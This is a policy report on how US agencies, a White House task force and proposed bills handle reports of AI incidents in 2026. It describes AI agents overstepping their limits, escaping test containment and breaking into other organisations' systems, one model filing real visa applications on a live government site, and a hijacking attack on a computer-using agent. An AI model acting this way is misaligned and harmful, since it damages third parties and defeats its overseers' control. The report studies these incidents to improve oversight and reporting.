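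The JCDC ran two exercises on AI incidents in 2024. The first brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft facility in Reston, Virginia. According to SecurityWeek, its aims included finding opportunities to share information about incidents involving AI-enabled systems and assessing how participants would respond. The second was in San Francisco. CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, with contributions from about 150 specialists.

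The playbook contains two checklists. The first is for proactively sharing malicious activity, suspicious behaviour or trends that others should know about, whether or not the company has suffered an incident. The second is for a particular incident or vulnerability, and covers what happened, how the company found out, which AI systems were involved, the technical traces, the effects and any steps taken so far. A company marks its submission under the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colour labels to set how widely recipients may share it. Red limits the information to the people who received it directly, and clear lets anyone pass it on.

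CISA may then check the information, combine it with other reports, remove the company's name and send out a warning. It may also help coordinate a fix. The playbook doesn't guarantee a reply or set a deadline for one, so a developer that needs help the same night would do better to phone someone it already knows at the agency.

The playbook's biggest limitation is that it's about cybersecurity incidents in which the AI is the target. The first exercise covered events serious enough to require intervention that actually or imminently jeopardized "the AI system", systems that it enabled or created, or the information on them. At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Alex Nelson sorted the roles that AI can play in an incident. Nelson noted that the role of victim or target fits a working definition shared with the "CISA playbook" (*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). AI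 that deceives people for an attacker, for example by writing better phishing messages, was listed as a separate role. The checklists would therefore help a developer whose weights were stolen far more than one whose chatbot wrote the code that locked up a hospital's computers.

It's unclear how much companies still use the playbook. Nelson's slide suggests that NIST still treated it as a reference in May 2026, but the slide is about definitions and is weak evidence of whether anyone submits the checklists. Under the agencies' October practices, reports of control incidents go elsewhere. The playbook probably serves mainly as a guide to what CISA finds useful, with the updated form as the more obvious way to file an ordinary report.

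### The FBI

A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, gave the FBI the lead in pursuing the attacker in a major cyber incident and the Department of Homeland Security, which now includes CISA, the lead in helping the victim. The two agencies pass reports to each other, so a company's report to one may also reach the other. A company can report to the FBI through a field office or the website of the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

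The field office is a much better choice for a frontier developer than the complaint center. The center received more than 850,000 complaints in 2024, many from people who had lost money to scams, and a short report of stolen model weights could easily wait in the same queue. An agent in a field office's cyber squad can visit the company, ask for the server logs before anyone deletes them, and bring in counterintelligence colleagues if the thief seems to work for a foreign state.

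FBI agents can then get a court order for the records of the company that rented out the attacker's server, seize the server, or ask a foreign police force to do so. Neither CISA nor the developer has these powers. In cases of cyber misuse, a developer's account records might identify the gang.

Companies often complain that they hear little back after they report. Some of that is unavoidable, because grand jury material is secret and agents don't want to warn a suspect. But companies can get useful help or information in return. After the FBI got into the Hive ransomware gang's network in 2022, it secretly gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack. A developer might learn from the FBI that the group behind a theft had also attacked two of the developer's competitors.

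After a control incident, the developer might worry about its own legal position. If its AI agent broke into a stranger's database, the company would be reporting its own product as the intruder, and federal prosecutors could conceivably argue that the company was reckless. Its lawyers would want to review the logs before anyone spoke to the FBI. This precaution is sensible for the company, but it delays the report when speed matters most to the victim. CISA and CAISI are easier to call because they can't prosecute anyone.

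The FBI is also missing from the other agencies' arrangements for AI testing. It isn't on the published list of TRAINS taskforce members, and it didn't write the October practices, although they cover legally required reports to law enforcement.

### CAISI's testing agreements and TRAINS

CAISI's relationship with developers grew out of testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, and three more developers followed in May 2026. The companies give CAISI access to their models and receive its findings, so they get information back more reliably through CAISI than through the other channels.

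In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers, who had early access to ChatGPT Agent, had found two new vulnerabilities in the product, which uses a computer on the customer's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, taken control of the computer it was using, and impersonated the customer on any website where the customer had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report.

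In that case, the government gave information to the company. An incident report would go from the company to the government, and the agreements' published terms don't require one.

Incident records would be a natural addition to these agreements, since CAISI's staff already handle unreleased models and confidential results. They could try to reproduce the behaviour on the model they had been given, but would also need the test environment and the logs.

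TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) is the route from CAISI to the rest of the government. The institute set it up in November 2024 to coordinate research and testing in areas such as nuclear and biological security, cybersecurity and military capabilities. Its members have expertise that CAISI lacks: the Energy Department's laboratories in nuclear weapons, the National Institutes of Health in biology, and CISA and the NSA in computer attacks. If an incident suggested that a model could find flaws in the software that runs power stations, CAISI could consult CISA and the NSA.

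But the taskforce exists to organize testing, and a member agency learns about a developer's incident only if CAISI passes it on. Developers may also be less candid if they don't know who will read what they send. A company comfortable with a dozen CAISI scientists reading transcripts of its agents' reasoning might not want those transcripts to go to several departments. CAISI could agree with each company in advance on who will receive what it sends.

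### The October 2026 practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published their first joint instructions on where to send reports of control incidents on 16 October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices. The last three, on reporting, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback on the document, according to ExecutiveGov.

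*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described the guidance as the government's most detailed on cybersecurity for the sealed environments used to test models. CISA said the guidance was aimed particularly at agents that companies have not yet released and that run with reduced safeguards. The government knows least about these agents because they have no customers who could notice a problem.

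National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the fullest account of the reporting stage. It recommends that a developer first notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including systems it only passed through to reach others. The developer should give the victims' security staff timelines and transcripts, which they can't get from their own logs. The developer should also share lessons with the other companies involved in the test, such as the evaluation contractor and the cloud provider.

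The developer should next meet its legal duties, including any to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA or law enforcement. It should then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses. A voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without authorization and why, not only on the systems it compromised.

This division of labour is sensible because the agencies can use different details of the same incident. If an agent escapes through a badly configured gateway and copies a stranger's database, CISA can use the address the intrusion came from and the flaw the agent exploited. CAISI can use the task the agent was working on, the point at which it left the test network, and any of its reasoning that explains the decision. The report to CAISI is more useful to anyone about to test a similar model.

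However, this order of steps relies on legal duties that hardly exist. CIRCIA's reporting duties are not yet in force. California's law covers few events, and reports under it don't normally go to CISA. For most control incidents in December 2026, the developer would have no legal duty to meet and would go straight to the voluntary step. A company could therefore follow the practices and tell the government only what it chose to.

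The agencies have also not settled which incidents are serious enough to report. The document says that some practices may apply only above a certain severity, but it leaves severity scores to future work and says each company should set its own criteria in the meantime. One developer might report every agent that reaches the open internet while another reports only those that cause damage, so CAISI couldn't tell from the number of reports which company had the safer agents.

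The NSA's announcement (NSA, 2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The joint document's definition doesn't require real-world impacts and includes incidents that never affect anyone outside the company. A security team that read only the announcement might not report an escape attempt that got past one control and failed at the next. CAISI would want to know about that attempt, because the company still has the full record and nobody has been harmed.

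Accounts of the last step, public notice, also differ. The National Law Review describes sharing information publicly when and where required, within the applicable timelines. The Vanguard USA describes sharing details where appropriate and as early as feasible. The second version is considerably broader because it applies even where no law requires disclosure.

Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so one of the practices is to set up a channel through which outsiders can report them. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive gave the example of a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic says went undetected for 72 days. He also objected that the practices are mainly for companies that train or test agents, and that the victims were doing neither. The channel helps victims only if they can tell that an AI agent was responsible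 and know which company to contact. Otherwise, their best option is the ordinary CISA form.

Companies have some reason to follow the practices even though they are voluntary. A National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so a developer that ignored them might have to justify that in court. But the prospect of lawsuits could also make companies more guarded, because a frank explanation of why an agent misbehaved, written for CAISI, could help a victim who later sues. The practices don't address legal privilege, which can keep lawyers' communications and some investigations out of court, and the article advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction.

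### What the NIST workshop found

NIST's work on incidents goes back to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST and CAISI to work with industry on including AI in the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams. Raunak and Cihon quoted its example of "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site. The May 2026 workshop was part of that work, and NIST announced the resulting report on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

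Participants were worried that no single company has all the evidence. According to ExecutiveGov, a model's developer, a reseller, a cloud provider and the operator of the interface may each control some of the technical records, and how an organization bought the product can limit what it can see. Participants wanted contracts to include incident notification, audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence. The federal channels are also affected, because a hospital that bought an AI tool from a reseller may have no right to the logs that the FBI wants, and the developer may not know that the hospital is a customer.

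They also recommended common formats for recording and reporting incidents. These would soon help CAISI, which would struggle to spot a pattern if five developers each described the same kind of escape differently.

MeriTalk reported that participants also described a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. In the hospital case, the prompts belong to suspected criminals, but the same system stores everyone else's prompts too. Participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If so, a report to any agency will usually describe something that is already over. It would then mainly help other developers and victims, so how quickly the agency passes the information on would matter as much as how quickly the agency receives it.

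NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports need to contain, and may update its guides to log management and to sharing information about cyber threats. It also plans a standing group of government, industry and academic specialists to exchange lessons. The plan has no deadlines, although developers have had somewhere to send reports of control incidents since October.

### What developers tell one another

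Developers may tell competitors about a threat before they tell the government. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. According to the Forum's issue brief of May 2026, sharing began as a pilot among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

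The agreement covers three categories of information, and the table shows how the earlier examples would fit.

| Category | What it includes | Likely use in the three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), malicious inputs, poisoned training data | The method that the gang used to make the chatbot write its code |
| Threats | Attackers, their methods and cyber threat indicators, where the aim is unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them | The stolen password and the foreign server that received the weights |
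| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or autonomous action | The escaped agent's ability to find and use the gateway's flaw |

Control incidents again fit the categories worst. A member could share what the escape revealed about the agent's abilities, but there is no category for an agent breaking into a company. The Forum says it keeps the scope narrow so that the material reaches the teams that can use it. It reports concrete security improvements at member companies in the first year but gives no numbers or examples, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share.

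Little of this material seems to reach the government through the Forum. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". The agreement also restricts how members may use what they receive. The brief lists nine permitted uses, including improving threat detection, testing models and preparing for incidents, and none of them is informing a federal agency. If a foreign intelligence service tried to steal one member's model weights and that company warned the other five, the NSA might not find out unless the targeted company also told it.

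The Forum favors caution, arguing that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also thinks that minor incidents and early warning signs belong in voluntary channels, since broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Both points are reasonable, but they don't justify keeping CISA and the NSA out altogether. Neither agency regulates AI developers, and the identity of a foreign group trying to steal weights isn't a commercial secret. The members could agree to pass on a short list of such facts automatically and keep the rest among themselves.

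### The AI information sharing center

The Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center that could have filled part of this gap. The center, led by the Department of Homeland Security with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Several industries, including banking and electricity, already have such centers, through which members exchange warnings and often work with CISA.

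The AI center does not appear to be operating as of December 2026. According to published accounts, the October practices direct developers to CISA, CAISI and the NSA. The accounts don't mention a center, although it would have been an obvious recipient. NIST's November plans also treat the sharing of AI incident information as still to be worked out.

A center would be most useful to organizations outside the AI industry. The Forum's members can warn one another about a jailbreak that produces ransomware, but the hospitals the ransomware will hit aren't members. CISA can warn the hospitals only if someone tells it first. A center that included both developers and hospitals could let developers warn hospitals directly, though many developers would probably want the same limits on the use of shared information as in the Forum.

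### Staff and money

CISA has far more people than CAISI, but its staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025, just as AI incidents became more common. The White House also asked Congress to cut the agency's budget for fiscal year 2026 by about $495 million, from roughly $3 billion.

CIRCIA will add to the workload. When CISA proposed the rule in 2024, it estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations and bring in about 210,000 reports by 2033. AI incidents would be a tiny share of these. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026, of agents taking unauthorized actions, and estimated that the real number was over 80. CISA's systems could easily take in 80 more reports, but an analyst who mostly handles ransomware may not recognize an important AI report.

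CAISI's staff could recognize it, but the center has little money. Congress's funding agreement for fiscal year 2026 set aside up to $10 million to expand it. At $250,000 a year for each specialist, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The center also has to test new models, write guidance and chair TRAINS. One person can read an incident report in an afternoon, but a small team could need weeks to check the developer's explanation against the agent's full record.

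The Energy Department's laboratories have more computing power and more staff with security clearances than CAISI, and already work with it through TRAINS. Borrowing their specialists for a serious incident would be quicker than hiring, provided the agencies and developers have agreed beforehand on who may see the logs.

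## The White House reporting demand and the bills in Congress

The federal government has made AI developers report to it once before. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later adopted. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president survey industries that matter to national defence. Reporting began at the end of January 2024. Companies had to describe their training plans and safety test results, and say who held their model weights and how they protected them.

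These reports covered a company's general position, so they were a poor way to learn about an incident. A theft of model weights might have appeared in the next set of answers, but companies didn't have to tell Commerce immediately. In other ways the arrangement was firmer than anything since, because a named department received the reports and anyone who wilfully refused to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting stopped.

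For most of the next two years, the White House relied on cooperation. In October 2026 it began to demand incident reports, this time without citing any statute.

### The Accord of 29 September

Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

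Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* sets out the four layers of oversight described in the one-page Accord. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. No layer involves telling the government about an incident. If the internal team discovered that an agent had broken into someone else's database, it would tell the board, which could keep the matter to itself.

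Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The signatories accepted that its measures might later become law or regulation.

### The demand of 9 October

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Besides Clayton, its leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

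The Force first acted publicly on 9 October, a day after Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had filed visa applications on the department's live website. The Force's leaders gave a statement to the news site Axios, which published it in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", the leaders wrote, and the process "is not optional". They also told companies to repair the damage, work with the owners of affected systems and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

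The demand is much broader than the state laws. It has no threshold for injuries or damage, applies to every AI company, and covers any incident "involving" a model, which could include a customer's misuse of a chatbot as well as an escaped agent. But companies would have trouble complying because the leaders didn't define an incident or name an office to receive the reports, and "immediately" could mean an hour after the first alarm or a day after the investigation ends. Anthropic had contacted both the State Department, as the owner of the affected website, and the Force itself, so the next company would probably do the same.

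The legal basis is weaker still. The leaders told companies to "honor their obligations" and mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the frontier laboratories, apparently meaning the Accord, but none of the Accord's four layers requires reporting. A White House task force can't create a legal duty for private companies by issuing a statement. Under the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, a president needs authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement also left the penalties unclear.

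Clayton's own remarks suggest that the October demand had not made reporting mandatory. On 17 October, eight days after the statement, MeriTalk described the Force as still considering mandatory reporting requirements.

Officials can still make life difficult for a company that ignores the demand, because other laws punish related conduct:

- Lying to the government. A company that answers an official's questions falsely can commit a federal crime, but silence alone usually isn't one. Hiding a breach from an agency that is already investigating is riskier. Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, was on probation for three years after a jury convicted him of concealing a 2016 hack from the Federal Trade Commission.
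- Selling an unsafe product. Kupor pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws in an interview that MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarizes. He also said officials wouldn't simply wait for companies to tell them they had done their work.
- Releasing a powerful model. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had resorted awkwardly to an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

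The Defense Production Act would be a more direct route. As long as Congress keeps renewing the survey power, Trump could order Commerce to survey developers about incidents, much as Biden did about training. His administration has shown it is willing to use the Act against an AI company. TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to invoke it to make Anthropic give the Pentagon full access to its models. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not incidents.

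### Emil Michael's reporting process

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counted the 120 days for its recommendations from that meeting, which would make the deadline 12 February 2027 rather than the start of that month. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which would presumably include control incidents.

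Michael got the job of building the reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, wrote that the system was meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a separate working group on the Accord. According to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*, the Force also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, whose members would include the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The participants didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

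The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the demand, Michael's assignment and the practices as steps in the same direction. They may be, but by 16 October the government had a voluntary system with named recipients and a compulsory one that existed only as an assignment. Michael could save time by adopting the agencies' definition of a control incident and their recipients, and adding a deadline.

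Michael has no regulatory power over companies. His department also complicates the job, because it buys AI models and had threatened one of its suppliers that February. A developer asked to explain in writing why its agent escaped might worry that the Pentagon would use the explanation in their next contract negotiation. Sending the reports to CAISI, which tests models and doesn't buy them for the armed forces, would avoid most of this problem, and CAISI could tell the NSA about any foreign connection.

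On 12 November, Michael told the Force about progress towards national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) noted that officials hadn't said which sectors would have to report or whether reporting would be voluntary. Five weeks earlier, the Force had said reporting was "not optional".

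### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review (2026), the task force will organize the department's civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, keep investigations from conflicting, recommend priorities, handle dealings with the Super Intelligence Force, incorporate the work of an earlier AI task force, and develop guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures.

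This gives incident reports a clearer path to investigators. The FBI and the department's National Security Division both have representatives on the task force, so a report that reached Clayton's Force could get to them through one point of contact. But the task force's stated targets are foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Weight theft and cyber misuse fit that description well. The task force would be interested in an escaped agent mainly if prosecutors suspected the developer of a crime.

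The task force may also require prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges, though the memorandum does not seem to require its approval. The National Law Review expects the notification requirement to slow investigations. Even a day's delay could matter if a thief is still copying weights.

A developer deciding whether to call the task force should assume that prosecutors may see its report, so the promised guidance on compliance is important. The department's Criminal Division already offers companies a good chance of avoiding prosecution if they promptly disclose their own wrongdoing, cooperate and repair the harm. If the task force explicitly extended that approach to control incidents, a company's lawyers would lose one of their better reasons to delay reporting.

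### Relief from liability

At the 12 November meeting, the Force's officials changed their approach and urged federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that agencies' existing enforcement standards might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Bloomberg contrasted this with the administration's earlier threats to punish companies for unsafe products.

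Accounts differ on who would benefit from liability relief. Bloomberg reported that the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* described relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. CNA likewise reported that officials discussed how critical infrastructure providers could come forward without fear of legal consequences.

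Geller's version seems more likely. He quotes the Force as referring to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which sounds like a bank or hospital that was attacked. On this reading, a hospital would get relief if a gang used a chatbot to break through its defences, and a frontier developer would get relief if its weights were stolen in an AI-driven attack. A developer whose agent escaped would get none, because nobody attacked the developer. Yet control incidents like this are the kind the government most needs developers to report.

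The relief is also limited because the Force can ask regulators to hold back, but it can't stop a victim from suing or a state from enforcing its own laws. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach four days after the meeting. Infobae noted that officials hadn't explained whether the relief would extend or replace the 2015 Act, which was due to expire in December.

None of these accounts describes reporting to the government as a condition of the relief. If reporting isn't required, a company could stay silent and still benefit, so the relief would give it little incentive to report. Regulators could fix this by offering leniency only to companies that tell CISA within, for example, three days.

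### The December meeting

Members of the Force met the six signatories on 3 December to set dates for the Accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for a board committee to review their compliance by then.

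CNA's account of the meeting gives no date for Michael's reporting process. The controls could still help, because they are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and a company that monitors for this will discover more of its own incidents. Those findings will go to its auditor and board. Kupor had suggested in October that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, but the government would need to know about an incident before it could verify how the company handled it.

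The six companies could easily add a promise to send the Force whatever incident reports their board committees receive. The promise would still be voluntary, but it would cover most of the leading developers by the end of January.

### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

The White House lacks a statute to back its reporting demand, but Congress could pass one. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Hugging Face breach came later. Moran's announcement, which the Gladewater Mirror published as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, describes how the bill would work.

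The Commerce Department would designate models whose capabilities pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have to report dangerous activity to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering it. The triggers include:

- attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
- theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
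- evidence that a model can accelerate the development of more powerful AI on its own
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks

A theft of weights would have to be reported even if nobody was hurt, unlike under the state laws. The hospital case is less certain because Moran's trigger concerns what a model could do. After a successful ransomware attack, the developer might have to report the model's capability but not the gang.

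Agents that defeat their containment, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, would probably count as evading oversight. The visa applications might not. According to Hoefer, Anthropic's model was supposed to complete a practice form and found the real one when the practice version failed to load, and nothing in that account suggests that it was trying to escape supervision. If the incident did count, Anthropic would have missed the seven-day deadline, because it discovered the problem in late September, on the 30th at the latest, and told the State Department on 8 October. Requiring a report for any uninstructed access to someone else's system would cover both cases and leave less room for dispute.

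A seven-day deadline falls between California's and the one in New York and Illinois. Moran would let companies file an initial report and add to it later, and a company can give short notice that model weights are missing before it finishes investigating, so there is little reason to allow more than three days for the first report.

For the most serious incidents, including evidence that a model can improve itself or cause serious risk to public safety, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. It would also be allowed to share reports with the intelligence community and law enforcement "where appropriate", but Moran's summary includes no deadline for doing so, so congressional leaders could learn about a self-improving model before the NSA did. The bill would be much more useful if Commerce had to send reports of weight theft to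 the FBI and the NSA within a day.

Moran's announcement mentions protections for sensitive and classified information but no penalty for a company that doesn't report. The table compares the bill with what the executive branch has tried so far.

| | What a company reports | Who receives it | Legal authority | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports, January 2024 to January 2025 | Training plans, security of weights, safety test results | Commerce Department | Defense Production Act | Fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
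| White House Accord | Results of controls and audits | The company's own board committee | None; voluntary | None |
| Demand of 9 October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | No office named; Anthropic told the Force and the State Department | None cited | None stated |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, within seven days | Secretary of Commerce | New statute | None in Moran's announcement |

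### Other bills

Several other bills would affect incident reporting, but none has become law. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the summer's breaches. According to Mandiner, the bill would require companies to report incidents or faults to the government and adopt a formal response procedure, with steps from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Moran's first bill has no such procedure, and a report to Commerce does little for the victim if the agent is still running.

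Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and his bipartisan House group introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would combine incident reports with published information about models, plans for severe risks and reviews by independent organizations. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was before the Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that the parts of his AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December.

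The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would also be "federalized" under the package, according to the office of Lori Trahan, Obernolte's co-author. Security agencies would be better off if Congress replaced Cal OES with a federal office that received every report directly. But if the federal law had weak triggers, the agencies could receive less than the states collect, and the states' broader powers would be gone.

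A June 2026 executive order lets developers volunteer their models for government testing before release. In the Senate, Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act (S.5061) would replace this with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Seeing models before release would help the NSA understand a later incident, though the review itself is not an incident report.

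Senate leaders, including John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a separate bill in September, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. They were considering letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test developers' products and demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could discover incidents that nobody had reported. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

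Trump suggested on 14 September that he wouldn't sign new rules because existing powers were adequate. A month later, his own task force wanted a reporting duty but had no law to base one on, which is a fairly good argument against his view. A coalition of advocacy groups had already told Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also asked Congress to let states go further than any federal minimum. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also called companies' voluntary reports "insufficient" and asked for mandatory ones, in remarks published by the institute.

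### Ortega's proposal

Alejandro Ortega proposed a more ambitious system in 2025, before any of these incidents. He compared frontier AI development with civilian nuclear power, aviation and biological research that could be misused, where the government already requires incident reports. In the first of his proposal's three phases, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, arguing that the system is acceptable on national security grounds. The developer would then have to notify a government agency of incidents, and finally the agency would help change the developer's security and safety procedures to prevent similar incidents.

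Moran's bill deals mainly with the second phase. The other two phases would add a written case and a role for the agency in repairs. The written case could supply a baseline for judging whether an incident revealed a greater danger than the developer had expected, which California's deception clause lacks. The agency's role in repairs would go beyond the October demand, under which companies are told to fix problems but officials have no process for checking that they did. The agency would need far more staff than CAISI has.

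But Ortega designed his system for incidents after a model's deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's model filed the visa applications during another, so a reporting system that began at release would have missed both. Moran has the better starting point because Commerce would designate models by capability. Congress could combine the two by requiring the national security case before a developer runs a powerful agent internally, when its safeguards are often weakest.

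### Threats or immunity

The Force threatened companies in October and offered some of them leniency in November. Supporters of threats can cite CNA's report that companies disclosed many of the summer's breakouts weeks or months afterward, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Liability relief doesn't remove the embarrassment of admitting that an agent broke into another company, or the effect on investors. A fine for not reporting gives a security chief an argument to use with colleagues who would prefer to wait.

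The threat of punishment works badly when nobody outside a company can detect a violation. Since 2021, federal regulators have required makers of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company left the dragging out of its reports. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. The authorities could punish Cruise because there was an injured person and a video. A control incident that stays inside a developer's network may leave neither, so a reporting law for AI would also need inspections, audits or whistleblower protections.

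Supporters of immunity argue that companies report less when they fear lawsuits. When the 2015 Act lapsed in the autumn of 2025, companies lost its protection for sharing threat information. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's information-sharing center, told Infosecurity Magazine (*CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, 2025) that sharing among members hardly changed, but organizations became less willing to share with the federal government. He also blamed staff cuts at federal agencies, and his account is one person's impression from one sector.

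Aviation offers better evidence. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent NASA confidential reports of safety problems since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and operators must report accidents separately. NASA now receives more than 100,000 reports a year, probably largely because people get the waiver only if they file and because the FAA, not NASA, imposes the penalties.

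The comparison with aviation only partly fits AI. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report, but there are so few frontier developers that removing a name wouldn't hide which one filed it. Pilots mostly fear losing a licence, which the aviation regulator controls, while developers have more to fear from lawsuits, state prosecutors and bad publicity, which no federal regulator can protect them from. Immunity might therefore produce many reports of near-misses, where there is no victim to sue, but do much less to increase reporting of break-ins.

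That suggests using both. Developers should have to report weight theft and intrusions into other people's systems, and face penalties if they don't, while they could report near-misses to CAISI in confidence. Congress took a similar approach to ordinary cyber incidents in CIRCIA, which lets CISA subpoena companies that don't report and limits how regulators can use the reports that companies do file. These limits protect only the report, so the company remains responsible for the underlying conduct. The November relief, by contrast, seems to excuse the conduct without requiring a report.

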